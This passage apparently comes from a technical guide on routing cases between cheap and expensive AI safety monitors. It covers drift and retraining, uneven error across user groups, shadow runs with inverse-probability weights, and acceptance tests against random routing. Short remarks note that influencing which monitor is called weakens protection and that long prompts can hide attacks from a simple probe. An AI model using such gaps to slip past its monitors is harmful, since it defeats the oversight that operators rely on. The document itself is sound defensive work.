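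The usual remedy is to keep retraining the selector on recent labelled cases. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, analysed how far back the training data should go. Their limit on the prediction error, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, is

√(*s* / (*ρW*)) + total change during the last *W* cases

Here *s* is the number of features that matter, *ρ* is the share of cases on which the operator runs every model, and *W* is the window, the number of past cases the selector learns from. A longer window reduces the first term because it contains more labels, but increases the second because more of those labels are out of date. If changes are frequent, the operator needs a short window and must check a larger share of cases to compensate.

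Lee and Wong simulated 4,800 requests with two abrupt changes. A router that never retrained achieved 96.9% of the performance of one that knew the true values, and retraining raised this to 97.6%, whether on recent data or on all past data. The small difference is specific to their simulated models, which had shared budgets and no attackers, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a safety selector would deteriorate. The simplest precaution is to keep every monitor on a fixed version where the supplier allows it, and to rerun the labelled set before accepting an update.

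### Uneven harm

Escalation can reduce the average error rate while raising it for some groups of users. Suppose a monitor is right on 60 of 100 cases from one group, and escalates 40 of them because its confidence is low. If it was right on 30 of those 40, it is right on only 30 of the 60 cases it keeps. Its accuracy for that group falls from 60% to 50% because it was less confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones.

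Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this on real data. They tested classifiers on five datasets and let them decline the cases they were least confident about. Average accuracy rose on all five. But when the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the classifier declined more cases. On sentence pairs, accuracy for the worst-served group rose only from 65% to 75% when the classifier declined half of all cases, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The worst-served groups had disproportionately many confident errors, which the confidence threshold did not filter out.

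Groups can also differ in how often their cases get a second check. When Hossen and colleagues ranked cases from all four languages together by confidence, the escalation rate differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Escalating an equal share of cases in each language removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy. But equal escalation doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, because the larger model may help more in some languages than in others.

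*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when an AI declines uncertain cases, some people get a decision made with AI help and others get one made without it. Whether the second group is worse off depends on how good the unaided reviewers are. Checking each decision-maker separately isn't enough to find out. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) constructs an example in which a classifier and a human expert are each right half the time and each treat two groups equally by a standard measure. Any division of the cases between them that is right more than half the time treats the groups unequally. Mozannar and Sontag's simulated moderators had a similar effect on false alarms in African-American English.

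The remedies all have costs:

- **Separate thresholds for each group.** In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), this cut violations of the permitted risk from between 9% and 11% to zero. But the system answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions.
- **A different confidence score.** Sahoo's team replaced the margin with the score of the most likely answer. On the bird images, the gap between the average share of cases answered and the share in the worst-served group fell from between 13 and 22 points to between 4 and 6, while overall error rose by about 2 points. On a second dataset, the new score raised the worst group's error by 5 to 7 points.
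- **Training for the worst-served group.** Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group, and declining uncertain cases then helped all the groups. This requires group labels for the training data.

Adding random noise to a confidence score also makes escalation more even across groups, because it weakens every link between the score and the case. Sahoo's team therefore compares each proposed remedy with noise. For one of the three classifiers on the second dataset, adding noise did at least as well as the new score on both evenness and error. Operators should report each group's error rate alongside its escalation rate, because the escalation rate alone could make added noise look like an improvement.

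### Missing labels

When a selector calls only A, nobody sees what verdict B would have given. If A passes a harmful case that B would have flagged, the log shows A's confident verdict with no sign of a mistake. Retraining on such a log can reinforce the error, since the selector gets no evidence that B does better on those cases.

A *shadow run* collects verdicts from the monitors that the selector didn't call. The operator picks cases at random, runs those monitors on them, and records the verdicts without changing the original decisions. In the running example, if the operator gets verdicts from both monitors on a random 10% of 10,000 cases, the monitors will disagree on about 32. A reviewer can label all of these, and about 7 will be harmful.

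To estimate totals for all traffic, the operator uses *inverse-probability weights*, counting each error found as 1 divided by the probability that its case was sampled. If 10% of cases are sampled at random, each error counts as ten. The method works even if the probabilities differ between cases, as long as the operator records them and none is zero. Lee and Wong also mention *doubly robust* estimates, which start from a model's prediction for every case and use the weighted sample to correct for the model's errors. These are usually more precise if the predictions are good.

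Shadow runs can't reveal errors that all the monitors share. To find those, a person has to review random cases in full, which is slow when harm is rare. Both monitors miss the same 10 harmful cases in every 10,000, so reviewing a random 2% finds one such miss per 50,000 cases on average. That takes 1,000 reviews, or 40 hours at the speed of the reviewers in Jain's experiment. The sample also has a 36% chance of including none of the 50 shared misses, which would make the estimate zero.

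Reviewers' mistakes make this harder. If a reviewer wrongly calls 1% of harmless cases harmful, the 1,000 reviews will produce about ten mistaken finds for every real one. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss before it enters the estimate.

Reviewing suspicious cases more often helps to find examples, but does much less for the estimate. Suppose that 500 of the 9,510 cases that both monitors pass have scores just below a threshold, and that these contain 6 of the 10 shared misses. The operator could review 20% of those 500 cases and 1% of the rest:

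| Reviews of cases that both monitors pass | Number of reviews | Shared misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of all of them | 190 | 0.20 | 22.1 |
| 20% of suspicious cases, 1% of the rest | 190 | 1.24 | 20.5 |

The same number of reviews finds six times as many misses. But the other four misses are cases where the monitors were confident, and each now has only a 1% chance of review and a weight of 100. The estimated total is therefore almost as uncertain as before. To learn how common confident shared errors are, an operator needs to review many cases at random.

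### Deliberate pressure

If someone can influence which monitor is called, protection falls towards that of the weakest monitor they can reach.

### An acceptance test

Before relying on a selector, an operator should compare it with simpler policies that cost no more. Suppose a call to A costs 1 and a call to B costs 10, and that a selector runs B on 30% of cases and A on the rest, for an average cost of 3.7. The table gives the alternatives for 10,000 cases, with a miss counting as ten false alarms in the last column:

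| Policy | Average cost per case | Misses | False alarms | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 50 | 200 | 700 |
| A, then B on A's flags; flag if both flag | 1.35 | 80 | 50 | 850 |
| B on a random 30%, A on the rest | 3.7 | 47 | 185 | 655 |
| Both on a random 28%, flagging if either flags; A alone on the rest | 3.7 | 38.8 | 228 | 616 |
| B alone | 10 | 40 | 150 | 550 |
| A, then B on what A passes; flag if either flags | 10.65 | 10 | 300 | 400 |

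Using B on every case costs nearly three times as much as the selector. At equal cost, the selector has to get its weighted errors below 616, the result of choosing at random between two good fixed policies. If they came to 640, the selector would beat A alone and random use of B but be worse than a policy that ignores the content of every case.

Random routing is hard to beat in practice. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations. None beat a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same average cost, and the worst trailed it by 10.5 percentage points. Most of the routers sent nearly all questions from a given source to one model, regardless of difficulty. The team's own router did respond to difficulty, but it didn't beat random choice either. Wang's team explains that routing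 can add little once the two models are well chosen.

The way an operator counts cost can also distort the comparison. Wang and colleagues found that a router can look efficient by using the expensive model mainly for questions with short answers, because those cost less. If monitors were charged by the word, a selector could likewise look efficient by leaving long conversations to the cheap monitor. That could let attacks through, since Kramár's simple probe missed nearly all the attacks hidden in long prompts. Charging each monitor's average cost for every case removes this incentive, and reporting results for long cases separately would show whether the problem remains.

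Passing such a test once is weak evidence if the operator picked the selector for its result. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) set limits on a router's error rate and on how many questions it could decline, tested many routers on an independent sample, and picked the cheapest one that met both limits. The cheapest router that passes has often passed by luck, and on new data 32% of the routers picked this way broke a limit, by 3.15 percentage points on average.

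| Rule for accepting a router | Situations in which a router passed | Accepted routers that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that met both limits | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Met both limits by 5 points | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Met both limits by 10 points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| Met both limits by 5 points after allowing for sampling error | 85.8% | 0.7% |

The last three rules also allowed routers somewhat more expensive than the cheapest that qualified. The safest of the four rules usually accepted a different router rather than none, and that router was typically more expensive to run. The permitted error rates were between 30% and 70%, far too loose for a safety monitor, so the margins of 5 or 10 points won't transfer directly, though a safety monitor's limit will also need to allow for sampling error. In an earlier example, a selector missed 34 of 200 harmful cases, or 17%. It should not yet pass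 a limit of 20%, because the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 22%.

The operator should set these limits separately for misses and false alarms, and apply them to each important slice as well as to the total. Many slices will have too few harmful cases to pass on their own. For those slices, and for any case where the selector's choice is uncertain, the operator should set a default that doesn't depend on the selector. A choice counts as uncertain if the case's features are missing, if the case resembles nothing in the training data, or if the predicted losses from two options are almost equal. When misses do serious harm, a sensible default in the running example is to run both monitors and flag the case if either one does.

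The conditions for switching off the selector should be written down before launch, when nobody has a stake in keeping it. *Agentic Routing* (2026) recommends releasing a new version of a router only if it lowers cost at equal performance or improves performance on the same budget, and otherwise returning to the previous version. For monitors, "equal performance" has to include the miss rate in each important slice.

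Random review finds extra misses too slowly for an operator to wait for proof of them. The operator should also return cases to the default after an update to any monitor, a sudden change in how often the selector calls each one, or a rise in disagreements during shadow runs. An operator can't safely switch the selector off without reserving enough capacity to run the default. If B normally handles 30% of cases, running it on all of them takes more than three times as many calls.
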